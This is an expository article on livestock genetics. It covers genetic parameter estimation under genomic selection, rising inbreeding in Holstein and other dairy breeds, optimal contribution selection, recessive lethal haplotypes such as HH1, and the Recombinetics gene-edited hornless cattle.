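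The method estimates heritability in a similar way, by finding the value at which the accuracy formula matches how well the predictions performed. It gave 0.33 for milk yield in US Holsteins, close to the 0.35 evaluators had assumed. It gave 0.14 for growth in a broiler population, compared with the original figure of 0.30, and the company that supplied the data now uses 0.13. The heritability may have fallen, or the original figure may have been too high.

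Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, tested the method on ten simulated generations selected only for production. They made the genetic correlation between the two traits worsen from 0 to about −0.55 by subtracting a growing share of production from the fitness trait. The simulation therefore tests whether breeders could detect such a change, not whether genomic selection causes it.

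With 100,000 animals per generation, the estimates based on production predictions stayed very close to the true correlation, and a run took less than an hour. With 5,000, the method underestimated the conflict, which could falsely reassure breeders of small populations.

### Recording and reweighting

Once breeders know that a trait is declining, they can record it and give it more weight in the index. The right weight depends on the correlation. Suppose breeders can predict growth and litter size perfectly, the two traits have the same genetic standard deviation, and selection on growth alone would raise it by 1 standard deviation per generation. Growth has a weight of 1 in the index, and the breeders want to keep litter size steady:

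| Genetic correlation | Weight on litter size | Change in growth | Change in litter size |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.31 | 0.31 | +0.95 | 0 |
| −0.58 | 0.31 (not updated) | +0.96 | −0.31 |
| −0.58 | 0.58 (updated) | +0.81 | 0 |

Breeders who kept the old weight would see growth continue as before while litter size fell. Updating the weight would stop the decline, but the loss in growth would rise from 5% to 19%. Real predictions of litter size are much less accurate, which would make the loss even larger. Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Interpretive Summary*, suggest recalculating the genetic parameters every generation and giving special attention to traits that increasingly conflict with production.

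Dairy cattle provide the best evidence that this remedy works. Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch educational site, calls dairy fertility an example of "corrective breeding". It says that breeders shifted their attention from milk towards health and reproduction from about 2000, and that genomic selection later made balanced improvement easier. In US national records, fertility and longevity began to improve after breeders could select on them directly, and DNA predictions then sped up the gains. Broiler breeders have also reduced leg disorders. In one programme that selected persistently against five limb problems, four became less common and the fifth got no worse, even though most had low heritability.

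*Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* cites research showing that DNA predictions are also useful for lameness and mastitis, an udder infection, as long as evaluators have performance records for both. When a specific problem is hard to record, Misztal and Lourenco recommend selecting on general measures such as survival or length of productive life. These measures can reveal harm that nobody has identified yet, but they have low heritability and their records arrive late.

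Groen Kennisnet's *Negative effects of animal breeding* (2024) explains that breeders usually notice harmful side effects only afterwards, because it takes time to tell a lasting trend from coincidence. Misztal and Gowane point out that declines in fitness traits are then slow to reverse, because most of these traits have low heritability.

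## Surveys of inbreeding and reliance on few sires

Selection also changes how closely the animals in a breed are related. If most farmers use the same few bulls, many calves are half-siblings, and breeders soon struggle to find unrelated mates for them. Calves of related parents are inbred and tend to be less fertile and less productive, partly because many harmful gene variants do damage only when an animal has two copies.

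### Pedigree inbreeding and runs of identical DNA

An animal's inbreeding coefficient is the expected share of its genes for which both copies come from the same ancestor. To calculate it from a pedigree, geneticists find each ancestor that the father and mother share, and count the animals on the path from the father through that ancestor to the mother. If the shared ancestors are not inbred themselves, the formula is:

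inbreeding = sum over all paths of (1/2)ⁿ

Here n is the number of animals on the path. If the parents are half-siblings with the same father, there is one path with three animals, and the calf's inbreeding is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. This method treats the oldest animals in the pedigree as unrelated, and it gives full siblings the same figure even though they inherit different DNA.

Geneticists can also measure inbreeding from runs of homozygosity, long stretches where an animal's two chromosome copies match at nearly every marker. They divide the total length of these runs by the length of the genome. Ablondi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2022), in *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle*, calculated inbreeding from both pedigrees and runs for 74,485 cows born between 2002 and 2020. The average was 7% from pedigrees and 17% from runs of at least a million DNA letters. The two figures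 can't be compared directly because runs also reflect ancestors who lived before the pedigree began. The correlation between the two measures in these cows was 0.68.

The length of a run indicates roughly how long ago the shared ancestor lived, because recombination shortens runs over time. According to a formula in *Linkage- and ROH-based genomic relationship matrices* (Wæge, Yu and colleagues, 2026), runs average about 10 million letters if the ancestor lived five generations back and about 2 million if it lived 25 generations back.

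For a whole breed, the rate of increase matters more than the level. It is linked to the effective population size, which is smaller when a breed loses variation faster:

increase in inbreeding per generation = 1 / (2 × effective population size)

An effective population size of 50 therefore corresponds to a 1% increase in inbreeding per generation, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treats as the limit for keeping a population healthy in the long term.

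### Slower per generation, faster per year

In theory, DNA testing slows the increase in inbreeding per generation, because it tells full brothers apart. A company can keep the best brother, reject the others and use their places for bulls from other families. In simulations by Wientjes and colleagues, genomic selection with own records kept a larger effective population size than pedigree selection.

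But breeders using DNA also turn over generations faster. In a hypothetical case, if the increase in inbreeding fell from 1.0% to 0.8% per generation while the generation interval fell from 5 years to 2.5, the yearly increase would rise from 0.20% to 0.32%.

Breeders can also lose the benefit per generation if they select more strictly. Companies now test many calves and keep only a few, and many companies want the same animals. "We refuse to use bulls that are not the best," the dairy geneticist Chad Dechow told Dairy Herd Management in *Holstein Inbreeding Reaching Moderate to High Levels*.

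### Italian and French surveys

Ablondi and colleagues compared Italian cows born in 2006–2010, before genomic selection, with cows born in 2015–2019. These are the rates at which inbreeding increased:

| Measure | Per year, before | Per year, after | Per generation, before | Per generation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree | 0.14% | 0.47% | 0.75% | 1.41% |
| Runs of identical DNA | 0.32% | 0.70% | 1.72% | 2.10% |

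The generation interval shortened by a factor of 1.8, which explains most of the 2.2-fold increase in the yearly DNA-based rate of inbreeding. However, inbreeding also rose faster per generation on both measures, so Italian breeders did not see the slowdown that theory predicted.

The estimates of effective population size for the latest generation, 55 from pedigree and 120 from DNA, are more reassuring than the table and hard to reconcile with it. By the formula above, an increase in inbreeding of 1.41% per generation implies an effective size of about 35, and 2.10% implies about 24. Both estimates had also grown since the 1990s. Ablondi and colleagues call the growth in the DNA-based estimate counterintuitive. They calculated that estimate from associations between distant markers, and suggest that selection from a more diverse set of candidates weakened those associations.

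The sample also includes few cows from the early period, with only about 3,900 born in 2006–2010 compared with more than 40,000 in 2016–2020, and farmers chose which cows to test.

Doublet and colleagues found a similar change in French Holstein bulls. Inbreeding measured from runs of homozygosity increased by 0.08% a year in 2005–2010 and by 0.55% a year in 2012–2015. The rate per generation also rose, from 0.39% to 1.36%. They found no such acceleration in two other French breeds, Montbéliarde and Normande, although yearly genetic gain had risen more in those breeds than in Holsteins.

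### Canadian and US trends

Canada has a long series of pedigree inbreeding figures, which Lactanet calculates each year from registered females, according to its *Inbreeding Update* (2022). Holstein heifers born in 2021 averaged 8.86%, according to Cowsmo's *CDN Inbreeding Update* (2022), which reprints Lactanet's text. The average for heifers born in 2024 was 9.99%, up from 9.61% a year earlier, according to The Bullvine's *Archive for Birkstead Holsteins*, which draws on Lactanet's August 2025 update.

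Trade reports give different figures for the yearly rise in inbreeding because they cover different periods. The Bullvine gives 0.25 percentage points a year, the average since 2010. The rise has been faster recently, at 0.38 points in the latest year and an average of 0.38 points a year from 2021 to 2024. The Bullvine article also calls the 9.99% figure genomic, but Lactanet's calculation uses pedigrees.

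US pedigree data are less clear. The Bullvine's *Archive for Inbreeding* lists the national average for Holstein inbreeding as 2.56% in 1987, 5.31% in 1997, 6.77% in 2007 and 7.78% in 2017. Inbreeding therefore rose by 0.28 percentage points a year in the decade to 1997, well before DNA selection, and by only 0.10 a year in the decade to 2017.

Records of 1.4 million cows from the company AgSource suggest a sharper recent increase. Dairy Herd Management reports that 76% of Holsteins born in 2011 were between 3.15% and 6.25% inbred, while 82% of those born in 2018 were between 6.25% and 12.5%. The two sources are hard to reconcile, since most of the 2011 cows were below the national average for 2007. They may cover different cows or trace pedigrees back to different dates. Together they show that US inbreeding is rising, but they aren't a reliable measure of how much the rise sped up after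 2009.

DNA-based inbreeding figures for US bulls have risen much more. The Bullvine's *Archive for Holstein Inbreeding* reports an increase from 5.7% to 15.2% among elite Holstein bulls between 2010 and 2020, while the number of active bulls fell from 2,734 to 1,079. These bulls are the most strictly selected animals in the breed, so their figures are a poor guide to inbreeding in the average cow.

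### A few fathers and two male lines

The Bullvine, citing Holstein Canada, reports that 20 bulls fathered about 23% of the Holsteins registered in Canada in 2025, averaging about 2,940 daughters each. Earlier research cited by Ablondi and colleagues found that companies used more sires to produce young bulls after genomic selection began, but the number of sires that produced half of the young bulls stayed about the same.

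Companies also sell semen across borders. Only about half of the fathers in the Italian study were Italian, and 23% came from the United States. This helps explain why a breed with millions of cows can have an effective population size of 49 to 127 in the six countries listed in *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis*.

According to The Bullvine, a 2015 study of 62,897 bulls by Yue, Dechow and colleagues found that 99.84% of active Holstein bulls in North America descended through their fathers' line from two bulls, Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief and Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation. The father's line is only one of many lines of descent, and its main genetic trace is the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the active bulls got nearly all their DNA from those two.

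This bottleneck predates genomic selection. Other male lines disappeared from commercial breeding about 40 years ago, when companies still relied on progeny testing. Researchers have since revived two of the lost lines, using semen from bulls born in the early 1950s that was stored in a US government gene bank.

### What inbreeding costs

Inbreeding depression is the loss of performance in inbred animals. CDN found it in milk yield, fertility, calving and longevity, but not in body shape or the percentages of fat and protein in milk. Each percentage point of inbreeding reduced milk yield by 18.4 kg per lactation. A later analysis of Canadian Holsteins put the loss at about 45 kg per point of pedigree inbreeding.

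At Canada's recent rate of increase in inbreeding, these estimates imply a loss of 7 to 17 kg of milk a year. The breeding values of US Holsteins for milk have been rising by about 136 kg a year, so inbreeding might cancel 5 to 13% of a similar gain. Breeders who care mainly about milk can therefore tolerate rising inbreeding for a long time. The trade-off is worse for fertility and survival, where genetic gain is slower. Losing variation could also slow future progress in every trait.

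In a 2026 study, researchers measured survival in 828,056 Italian Holsteins by recording whether each cow stayed in her herd from one calving to a later one. For each additional percentage point of pedigree inbreeding, a cow's chance of reaching a second calving fell by 0.28 percentage points. Part of this drop probably occurs because inbred cows give less milk and farmers cull poor producers. When the researchers adjusted for milk yield, the effect fell to 0.13 percentage points.

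The effect was larger over longer periods. Only 29% of cows stayed from their first calving to their fourth, and the most inbred tenth were 2.9 percentage points less likely to do so than the least inbred tenth. DNA-based measures showed larger effects in a smaller group of tested cows, where the gap between the extreme tenths reached about 10 percentage points for survival to a third calving. Runs longer than 2 million DNA letters were associated with lower survival, but shorter runs were not. Inbreeding from recent ancestors therefore seems to do more harm than inbreeding from distant ones, perhaps because earlier selection removed some of the most harmful old variants.

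The researchers also compared predicted and actual survival. Between the 2015 and 2020 birth years, breeding values for reaching a second calving rose by 3.6%, but actual survival rose by only 0.9%. They suggest inbreeding as a possible reason, but it can explain only a small part of the gap. Average inbreeding rose by 1.44 points over those years. At a loss of 0.28 points of survival per point of inbreeding, that accounts for about 0.4 points.

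### Optimal contribution selection

Breeders can limit inbreeding by choosing both which bulls to use and how much to use each one. The standard method, optimal contribution selection, calculates how much each animal should contribute to give the next generation the highest average merit while keeping average kinship below a limit. The kinship of two animals is the expected inbreeding of a calf born to them.

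Suppose a breeder has three bulls that are not inbred. Bull A has a breeding value of 100, his full brother B has 90, and an unrelated bull C has 80. Kinship is 0.25 between full brothers, 0 between unrelated bulls, and 0.5 between a bull and himself. To get average kinship, the breeder multiplies each pair's kinship by both bulls' shares of the calves and adds up the results, counting each bull's pairing with himself once and each pairing of two different bulls twice. If A and B each father half the calves, average kinship is (¼ × 0.5) + (¼ × 0.5) + (½ × 0.25), or 0.375.

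| Share of calves | Average merit of fathers | Average kinship |
|---|---|---|
| All from A | 100 | 0.50 |
| Half from A, half from B | 95 | 0.375 |
| Half from A, half from C | 90 | 0.25 |
| Best mix with a limit of 0.30: 68% A, 13% B, 19% C | 94.8 | 0.30 |

The best mix has almost the same merit as using the two brothers equally, but much lower kinship. Real programmes use more bulls and set the limit relative to the current population. *Restructuring breeding programs 1*, a pig-breeding simulation, limits the rise in average kinship each generation to 1% of the remaining distance to 1. If average kinship is 0.10 now, the limit for the next generation is 0.109.

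Simulations suggest that breeders lose little genetic gain under moderate limits. In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values*, limiting the increase to 0.5% gave 2.3% more genetic gain and 10% less inbreeding after 50 generations than selecting on breeding values alone. Stricter limits gave more long-term gain but slowed early progress. *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs* found that the method reduced inbreeding rates by 3 to 10%, while genetic gain changed by between −1.0% and +2.1%.

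How well the method works depends on how it measures kinship. Wæge and colleagues simulated ten generations with a target inbreeding rate of 0.5% per generation. When they traced each piece of chromosome back through the pedigree, inbreeding stayed below the target and merit reached 6.3 standard deviations. When they used a marker-based measure re-centred on each generation's current variant frequencies, merit reached 8.0 but inbreeding was high. In a separate test on the same simulated populations, this measure gave an inbreeding rate of 0.06% per generation when the true rate was 0.38%.

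### Five local breeds

If genomic selection itself caused faster inbreeding, most breeds that adopted it should show an increase. *Impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity* examined five local European breeds using both pedigree and DNA, with between 4,466 and 193,489 tested animals per breed. After genomic selection began, rates of inbreeding and kinship changed as follows:

| Breed | Country | Change in rates |
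|---|---|---|
| Meuse Rhine Yssel | Netherlands | Increased |
| Tarentaise | France | Increased |
| Norwegian Red | Norway | Decreased |
| Abondance | France | Decreased |
| Vosgienne | France | Decreased |

Breeders used younger fathers after genomic selection began, as in Holsteins, but the top ten bulls contributed more evenly. Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity in 5 local cattle breeds* (2026) also reports that changes in inbreeding did not always coincide with the start of genomic selection. The researchers therefore think management, including the use of optimal contribution selection in Norwegian Red, had more influence.

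This study also compares periods before and after genomic selection began, so it can't rule out that inbreeding in the three improving breeds would have fallen further without it. But faster genetic gain in Montbéliarde and Normande did not bring faster inbreeding either. Canadian breeders had also slowed inbreeding per generation before they used DNA. *Rates of inbreeding and genetic diversity in Canadian Holstein and Jersey cattle* (2011) found a lower rate in Holsteins than in the 1990s, and Ablondi and colleagues credit a Canadian policy of considering each animal's average relationship to the breed.

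The most likely explanation is that genomic selection makes rapid inbreeding easier, by shortening generations and helping breeders identify the same top animals, while management determines how much inbreeding occurs. Inbreeding is hard to manage in Holsteins because thousands of farmers and several competing companies choose the bulls. A farmer who passes over the most popular bull gives up some genetic merit in his own herd, while the benefit of lower kinship is spread across the breed.

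Italian farmers can get mating advice through a web tool, though Ablondi and colleagues don't know how many use it routinely. The advice helps a farmer avoid pairing a cow with a close relative, so her calf is less inbred. But it does little to lower kinship across the breed if every farmer still chooses from the same few bulls.

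## Lethal gene variants found in the DNA database

Inbreeding does part of its damage through recessive lethal variants, which kill an embryo or calf that inherits two copies. An animal with only one copy, called a carrier, is usually healthy. Breeders had known about a few of these variants for decades because some affected calves were born deformed. But when a variant kills embryos early in pregnancy, the farmer notices only that the cow is back in heat and needs another insemination. This is common because most inseminations fail anyway. Around 2011, only 31% succeeded in US Holstein cows.

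Carrier bulls didn't stand out in the fertility evaluations either. If 5% of cows carry the same variant as a bull, he loses a quarter of his embryos with those cows, or 1.25% of all his embryos. This lowers his conception rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.3 points among bulls. Genomic breeding values largely miss these variants too, because the harm depends on which two animals a farmer mates.

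### Haplotypes that no living animal has twice

In 2011, geneticists at the USDA published a way to find lethal gene variants in the DNA profiles that breeders had collected for genomic selection. They searched apparently healthy animals for haplotypes that many animals carried in one copy but none carried in two, so they needed no samples from dead embryos.

They divided the chromosomes into segments of up to 75 markers, most of them 4 to 7 million DNA letters long. For each haplotype, they calculated how many animals should have two copies if it were harmless and mating were random:

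expected number with two copies = (number of animals / 4) × (share of carriers)²

The share of carriers is squared because both parents must be carriers, then divided by 4 because each parent has a one-in-two chance of passing on the haplotype.

About 4.5% of the 58,453 Holsteins in the study carried a haplotype on chromosome 5, later named HH1. If mating were random, about 30 animals would be expected to have two copies ((58,453 / 4) × 0.045²), but none did. Using the actual matings, the geneticists expected 23. With either estimate, the probability of finding none by chance is below one in a billion.

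The geneticists picked the 11 haplotypes with the most animals missing and checked them against nearly 16 million insemination records. They looked at matings between a carrier bull and the daughter of another carrier bull. Such a daughter has about a one-in-two chance of being a carrier herself, so a lethal haplotype should kill about one embryo in eight. That would lower the conception rate by 3.9 percentage points in Holsteins and 4.6 in Jerseys. These are the results for all 11, using the expected numbers from actual matings:

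| Haplotype | Breed | Expected with two copies | Found | Change in conception rate (points, ± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JH1 | Jersey | 90 | 0 | −3.7 ± 0.2 |
| Chromosome 15 | Holstein | 46 | 0 | −0.9 ± 0.3 |
| HH1 | Holstein | 23 | 0 | −3.1 ± 0.3 |
| Chromosome 2 | Jersey | 21 | 0 | −0.3 ± 1.6 |
| Chromosome 19 | Brown Swiss | 14 | 0 | +0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Chromosome 7 | Holstein | 10 | 0 | −1.5 ± 0.9 |
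| Chromosome 7 | Jersey | 10 | 0 | +1.5 ± 0.9 |
| HH2 | Holstein | 9 | 0 | −3.0 ± 0.8 |
| Chromosome 25 | Jersey | 9 | 0 | +0.3 ± 0.7 |
| BH1 | Brown Swiss | 9 | 0 | −3.4 ± 1.5 |
| HH3 | Holstein | 7 | 0 | −3.2 ± 0.4 |

The geneticists considered five haplotypes confirmed and named them. The insemination records already showed the drop of about three points in conception rate, but nobody had known which matings to compare until the DNA search produced a shortlist. The geneticists then used the fertility records to check which candidates were real. The DNA evidence alone would have been misleading, because the Holstein haplotype on chromosome 15 had the second-largest number of missing animals but too small an effect on conception for a lethal variant. The geneticists suggested that errors in the marker map, chance, or deaths after birth might explain the six candidates that failed the check.

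In Brown Swiss, the breed with the fewest records, neither result seems to have held up. BH1 passed with only 936 informative matings, and evaluators dropped it in December 2018 because its effect was no longer significant, according to Nicolazzi and Wiggans. The candidate on chromosome 19 failed, but *New fertility and stillbirth haplotypes and changes in haplotype status* (VanRaden, Null and colleagues, 2013) announced a Brown Swiss haplotype called BH2. The two are probably the same, because BH2 lies within the same region and about 15% of animals carried each. BH2 kills calves at birth or in the following weeks, which conception records could not reveal. Performance records can show whether a haplotype is lethal only if there are enough of them and they cover the right trait.

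### Chief and the APAF1 gene

Every copy of HH1 appeared to trace back to Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, the bull born in 1962 who founded one of the two surviving male lines of North American Holsteins. He had more than 16,000 daughters and 500,000 granddaughters, and about 14% of the breed's genes come from him.

To find the damaged gene, researchers first looked for living animals that had inherited HH1 from one parent and a fragment of it from the other. These animals had two copies of the fragment and were healthy, so the lethal variant had to be elsewhere in HH1. Eight such animals narrowed the search from 7.1 million DNA letters to 3.2 million. The researchers then compared the DNA sequences of Chief and three of his sons, two of whom were carriers. Of nearly 1,600 variants in the region, only one changed a protein. It puts a stop signal in the middle of the APAF1 gene, cutting off more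 than half of the protein.

Cells use this protein to destroy themselves in an orderly way, which is necessary for the nervous system to develop. Most mice without the gene die before birth. In a test of 758 cattle, all 497 animals with HH1 had one copy of the broken gene and none of the others did. Commercial laboratories later tested 246,773 Holsteins and found 5,299 carriers. By the formula above, about 28 animals should have had two copies, but again none did.

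In 2016 the researchers estimated the damage by multiplying the number of cows by the chance that both parents pass on the variant:

30 million cows × (0.045 / 2)² = about 15,000 abortions a year worldwide

Over 35 years this comes to 525,000 abortions, or $420 million at $800 each. These figures are rough because they assume that 4.5% of animals were carriers in every country throughout the period. In the United States, more than 8% were carriers in the 1980s and 1990s, which by the same calculation would mean 48,000 abortions a year. The cost per abortion is also uncertain. Another USDA estimate from 2016 valued an average lost pregnancy at $200, which would reduce the total to $105 million.

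The researchers also credit Chief with about $30 billion of extra milk, some 70 times the estimated loss. This figure is even rougher. They assumed an advantage of two litres a day over an average bull of 1962, scaled by Chief's share of the breed's genes. They did not subtract the cost of feed from the milk's sale value or account for the other good bulls that breeders could have used instead.

Breeders did not need the broken gene to raise milk yields. Chief's son Valiant did not inherit it and still had more than 36,000 daughters. Among the DNA-tested daughters of carrier bulls, those with HH1 had slightly lower predicted milk yields than those without it.

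The share of US Holsteins carrying HH1 fell from over 8% to about 3% in 2010 and 2% in 2015. Breeders received the first HH1 results in August 2011, so most of the decline came before the test. Embryo deaths alone would have lowered the share too slowly, since one generation of them reduces it only from 8% to 7.7%. The geneticists who discovered HH1 think selection for fertility and related traits was the likely cause. If so, breeders selecting on performance were reducing a defect they didn't yet know about.

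### A lethal deletion that raises milk yield

In Nordic Red cattle, selection had the opposite effect. *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production* (Kadri, Sahana and colleagues, 2014) describes a deletion on chromosome 12 that removes four genes, including RNASEH2B, which mouse embryos need to survive. Carriers made up 32% of Finnish, 23% of Swedish and 13% of Danish Red cattle, but no living animal had the deletion on both copies of the chromosome.

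The researchers first compared the fertility evaluations of 10,099 progeny-tested bulls from several breeds with the bulls' DNA, and found the strongest association on chromosome 12. At some markers there, many calves' DNA appeared not to match their parents', which suggested that part of the chromosome was missing. The researchers then analysed 3.2 million inseminations. When a carrier bull mated with a carrier's daughter, the failure rate was about 2 percentage points higher than normal by day 35 and 5 points higher by day 150. They estimated that a fifth of the embryos with two copies of the deletion died in the first 35 days and another fifth after day 150.

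The same haplotype was associated with higher yields of milk, fat and protein. Breeders selecting for milk therefore favoured carriers without knowing it. If carriers have a fraction s more offspring than other animals and every embryo with two copies dies, the deletion's frequency settles at:

frequency = s / (1 + 2s)

If we assume, for illustration, that carriers have a 10% advantage, the deletion's frequency would be 0.083 and about 15% of live calves would be carriers. The frequency would stay at that level as long as breeders kept selecting for milk in the same way.

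Kadri and colleagues think the deletion itself probably raises milk yield, but they could not rule out another variant nearby. This matters to breeders because recombination could eventually separate the higher yield from the deletion's harm only if different variants cause them. Kadri and colleagues count this as at least the seventh case in livestock where a variant that is harmful in two copies stays common because one copy is useful. Another is the halothane gene in pigs, which adds muscle in carriers.

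Not every lethal variant brings a benefit. *A 0.5-Mbp deletion on bovine chromosome 23* links a second deletion in Nordic Reds to stillbirth and reports no evidence that it affects other traits in the breeding goal. Fewer animals carry this deletion than the first.

A follow-up by Kadri, Sahana and colleagues, *Efficiency of haplotype-based methods to fine-map QTLs and embryonic lethal variants*, used the chromosome 12 deletion to compare the two ways of searching. Counting missing animals gave a stronger signal than fertility records did. In Danish Reds, where carriers were rarest, the fertility analysis detected nothing, while the DNA search gave a signal too weak to pass a threshold that allows for the number of haplotypes tested.

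Lethal variants may explain part of the conflict between milk yield and fertility, but the known ones can't explain much of the past decline in fertility. The USDA geneticists calculated that eliminating any one of their five haplotypes would raise conception rates by less than one percentage point. Kadri and colleagues estimated that about 30 lethal variants, each at a frequency of 5%, would be needed to account for a quarter of the increase in failed inseminations.

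### Rare variants and popular sires

The USDA began repeating the search every month as new DNA profiles arrived. In 2013 Hoard's Dairyman, a dairy farming magazine, reported two more Holstein haplotypes. French researchers had found HH4, which 7.2% of French Holsteins carried, partly because of a bull called Jocko Besne. They expected 49 animals with two copies and found none. In North America only 0.7% of Holsteins were carriers and the expected number of animals with two copies was below one, so finding none there was uninformative.

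The share of Holsteins carrying the HH5 variant rose from under 1% before 2000 to 5% by 2013 because of one popular sire. Companies had chosen him for his merit, and neither his own health nor his daughters' milk records would have revealed the problem. Losses become noticeable only when a sire's descendants start mating with one another, and by then the variant is common.

A larger database makes it possible to find rarer variants. With 58,453 animals, a variant needs to be in about 2.6% of them before the formula predicts ten animals with two copies. With 5.6 million, the number of Holsteins in one recent study, the variant needs to be in only 0.27%.

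### Defects first seen in sick calves

This search missed some harmful variants, which farmers noticed first. In 2015 German farmers reported calves that lost their appetite and weight and had diarrhoea that veterinarians couldn't cure. The calves had cholesterol deficiency, caused by a mutation in the APOB gene. The mutation had arisen in a haplotype that was already common and harmless, and the marker chip could not distinguish the old version from the new one. Many healthy animals had two copies of the harmless version, so the search found no striking lack of animals with two copies of the haplotype.

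Evaluators used pedigrees to separate the two versions of the haplotype. The harmful one came through a bull called Maughlin Storm, and the harmless one through Willowholme Mark Anthony. But they could not determine the version in 45% of the about 56,600 Holsteins with the haplotype in the August 2015 US evaluation. Telling the versions apart reliably required a direct test for the mutation.

*Identification of a putative haplotype associated with recumbency in Holstein calves* (Dechow, Frye and Maunsell, 2022) describes 34 calves on four US farms that had muscle weakness and could not stand without help, although they were alert and ate well. Farm staff put down 21 of them, and seven recovered. The researchers compared the DNA of 18 affected calves with that of 26 healthy relatives. All 18 affected calves and one healthy relative had two copies of the same version of a stretch of chromosome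 16.

Dechow and colleagues explain that the missing-animal search was unlikely to find this defect because animals with two copies are in the database. Affected calves may look normal at birth, so farmers take DNA samples from them as usual, and some never become ill.

*New mutation within a common haplotype is associated with calf muscle weakness* (2024) traced the likely mutation to a bull called Southwind, born in 1984. The mutation again lay within an older, common haplotype. Of 46 heifers that inherited two copies from Southwind, 52% died before 18 months, compared with 2.4% of non-carriers. The true death rate may be higher, because farmers may have tested only the healthier calves. But Holstein Association USA (2024) reports that several cows and two bulls with two copies showed few signs of weakness.

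Evaluators are still correcting their lists of carriers. In August 2026, CDCB changed the status of some animals for cholesterol deficiency and muscle weakness after receiving a large batch of direct gene tests. *Muscle Weakness* (2024) reports 19 carriers among 50 bulls tested in Poland, all of which had a known carrier in their pedigree.

### Carriers since 2011

Once breeders can identify carriers, they can stop using them or avoid mating them with each other. Norman, Null and VanRaden (2022), in *Evidence of selection against recessive defects*, compared the share of carriers among US dairy cattle in 2011 and 2021:

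| Defect | Breed | Carriers in 2011 | Carriers in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH0 (brachyspina, a spinal defect) | Holstein | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| HH1 | Holstein | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| HH2 | Holstein | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| HH3 | Holstein | 6.8% | 1.9% |
| HH4 | Holstein | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| HH5 | Holstein | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| HH6 | Holstein | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| JH1 | Jersey | 23.3% | 9.7% |
| JNS (a nerve disorder) | Jersey | 3.6% | 7.2% |

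The share for BH2 fell by two-thirds in Brown Swiss, to 5.7%. In Ayrshires, a much smaller breed, the shares for two fertility haplotypes were 18.5% and 19.9%, only slightly lower than in 2011.

Late discovery explains some of the increases. Evaluators did not include HH6 until December 2018, and researchers had only recently identified JNS. HH5 is harder to explain, because breeders had been able to identify carriers since 2013. Norman and colleagues report that carriers sometimes became more common before a variant's discovery and that breeders then selected against them. HH5 may therefore have peaked after 2011 and already been falling by 2021, but figures for only those two years can't show this. HH1 had been declining for years before anyone could test for it, so the decreases don't prove that testing worked.

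Breeders have only a modest financial reason to remove carriers altogether. In 2016 USDA researchers estimated that the known defects cost US dairy farmers nearly $11 million a year, which was less than $1 per Holstein but almost $6 per Ayrshire. About 24% of the Holstein bulls on the market carried at least one defect. Their average net merit was $85 lower than that of other bulls, so farmers could have avoided them without giving up genetic merit. But excluding them all could have increased inbreeding. The researchers who discovered HH1 recommended using computer mating programs to avoid mating carriers with each other. This prevents the deaths at little cost, but it leaves the variants in the breed, so farmers have to keep testing.

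## Bacterial DNA in gene-edited hornless cattle

Geneticists found most of the lethal variants by reading DNA that cattle already had. The Minnesota company Recombinetics instead changed the DNA of dairy cattle so that they would not grow horns. It used gene editing, which rewrites DNA at a chosen position, rather than genomic selection. The edit worked, but it left bacterial DNA in the cattle, and nobody noticed for several years.

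### Why breeders wanted hornless dairy cattle

Horned cattle can injure each other and their handlers, so most farmers destroy the horn-producing cells of young calves or cut the horns off later. Both procedures are painful. *Comparison of gene editing versus conventional breeding* (Mueller, Cole and colleagues, 2019) reports that 94% of US dairy producers routinely do one or the other.

Some cattle are naturally hornless, or polled. One copy of a polled variant is enough to make an animal hornless, so a bull with two copies has only hornless calves. Polled variants are common in beef breeds but rare in dairy breeds. In March 2018, only 3 of 3,084 registered Holstein bulls, and none of 520 Jersey bulls, were in active use and had two copies. Polled dairy bulls also averaged $100 less in net merit than horned ones, because breeders selecting for milk had worked mostly with families that happened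 to be horned, not because the variant itself reduces merit.

Mueller and colleagues simulated 20 years of breeding under several policies. In the versions with editing, breeders each year cloned the top 1% of bulls that lacked two polled copies, and edited the clones to have both. These are the average results for Holsteins at the end:

| Policy | Frequency of the horned variant | Inbreeding | Net merit |
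|---|---|---|---|
| Select on net merit alone | 0.99 | 6.1% | $3,222 |
| Prefer polled bulls | 0.23 | 6.8% | $2,871 |
| Prefer polled bulls, with editing | 0.09 | 6.2% | $3,271 |
| Use only bulls with two polled copies | 0.01 | 17.5% | $2,545 |
| Use only bulls with two polled copies, with editing | 0.01 | 8.8% | $3,211 |

A calf grows horns only if it inherits the horned variant from both parents. If the variant's frequency is 0.23, about 5% of calves would have horns under random mating. Ordinary breeding could therefore remove most horns in 20 years, but it would lower net merit by about $350. A strict ban on horned bulls would lower net merit by nearly $700 and would almost triple inbreeding. Editing avoided most of these losses, although part of its advantage may come from the extra clones of top bulls. One of the four researchers worked for Acceligen, a Recombinetics company that develops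 edited cattle.

### How Recombinetics made the edit

In *Production of hornless dairy cattle from genome-edited cell lines*, Carlson, Lancto and colleagues (2016) copied the Celtic variant for hornlessness, which is common in beef cattle. In this variant, a stretch of 212 DNA letters on chromosome 1 occurs twice, and the second copy replaces 10 letters. The hornless variant usually found in Holsteins and Jerseys duplicates 80,128 letters and would probably have been much harder to reproduce.

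The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They treated cattle cells with TALENs, enzymes designed to recognise a particular DNA sequence and cut the chromosome there.
2. They gave the cells a repair template, a piece of DNA about 1,600 letters long that contained the Celtic variant with ordinary cattle sequence on either side. A cell repairing the cut can line up the matching sequence and copy the variant into its own chromosome.
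3. They tested the cells and picked ones with the edit.
4. They cloned those cells by transferring their nuclei into cow eggs, then implanted the embryos in cows.

The template came inside a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA. Laboratories often use plasmids because growing them in bacteria is cheap. The cell was supposed to copy only the variant, not the rest of the plasmid. In *A scientific hitch*, Carlson told the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that in 2013 the company knew of no other way to make an exact copy of the Celtic variant.

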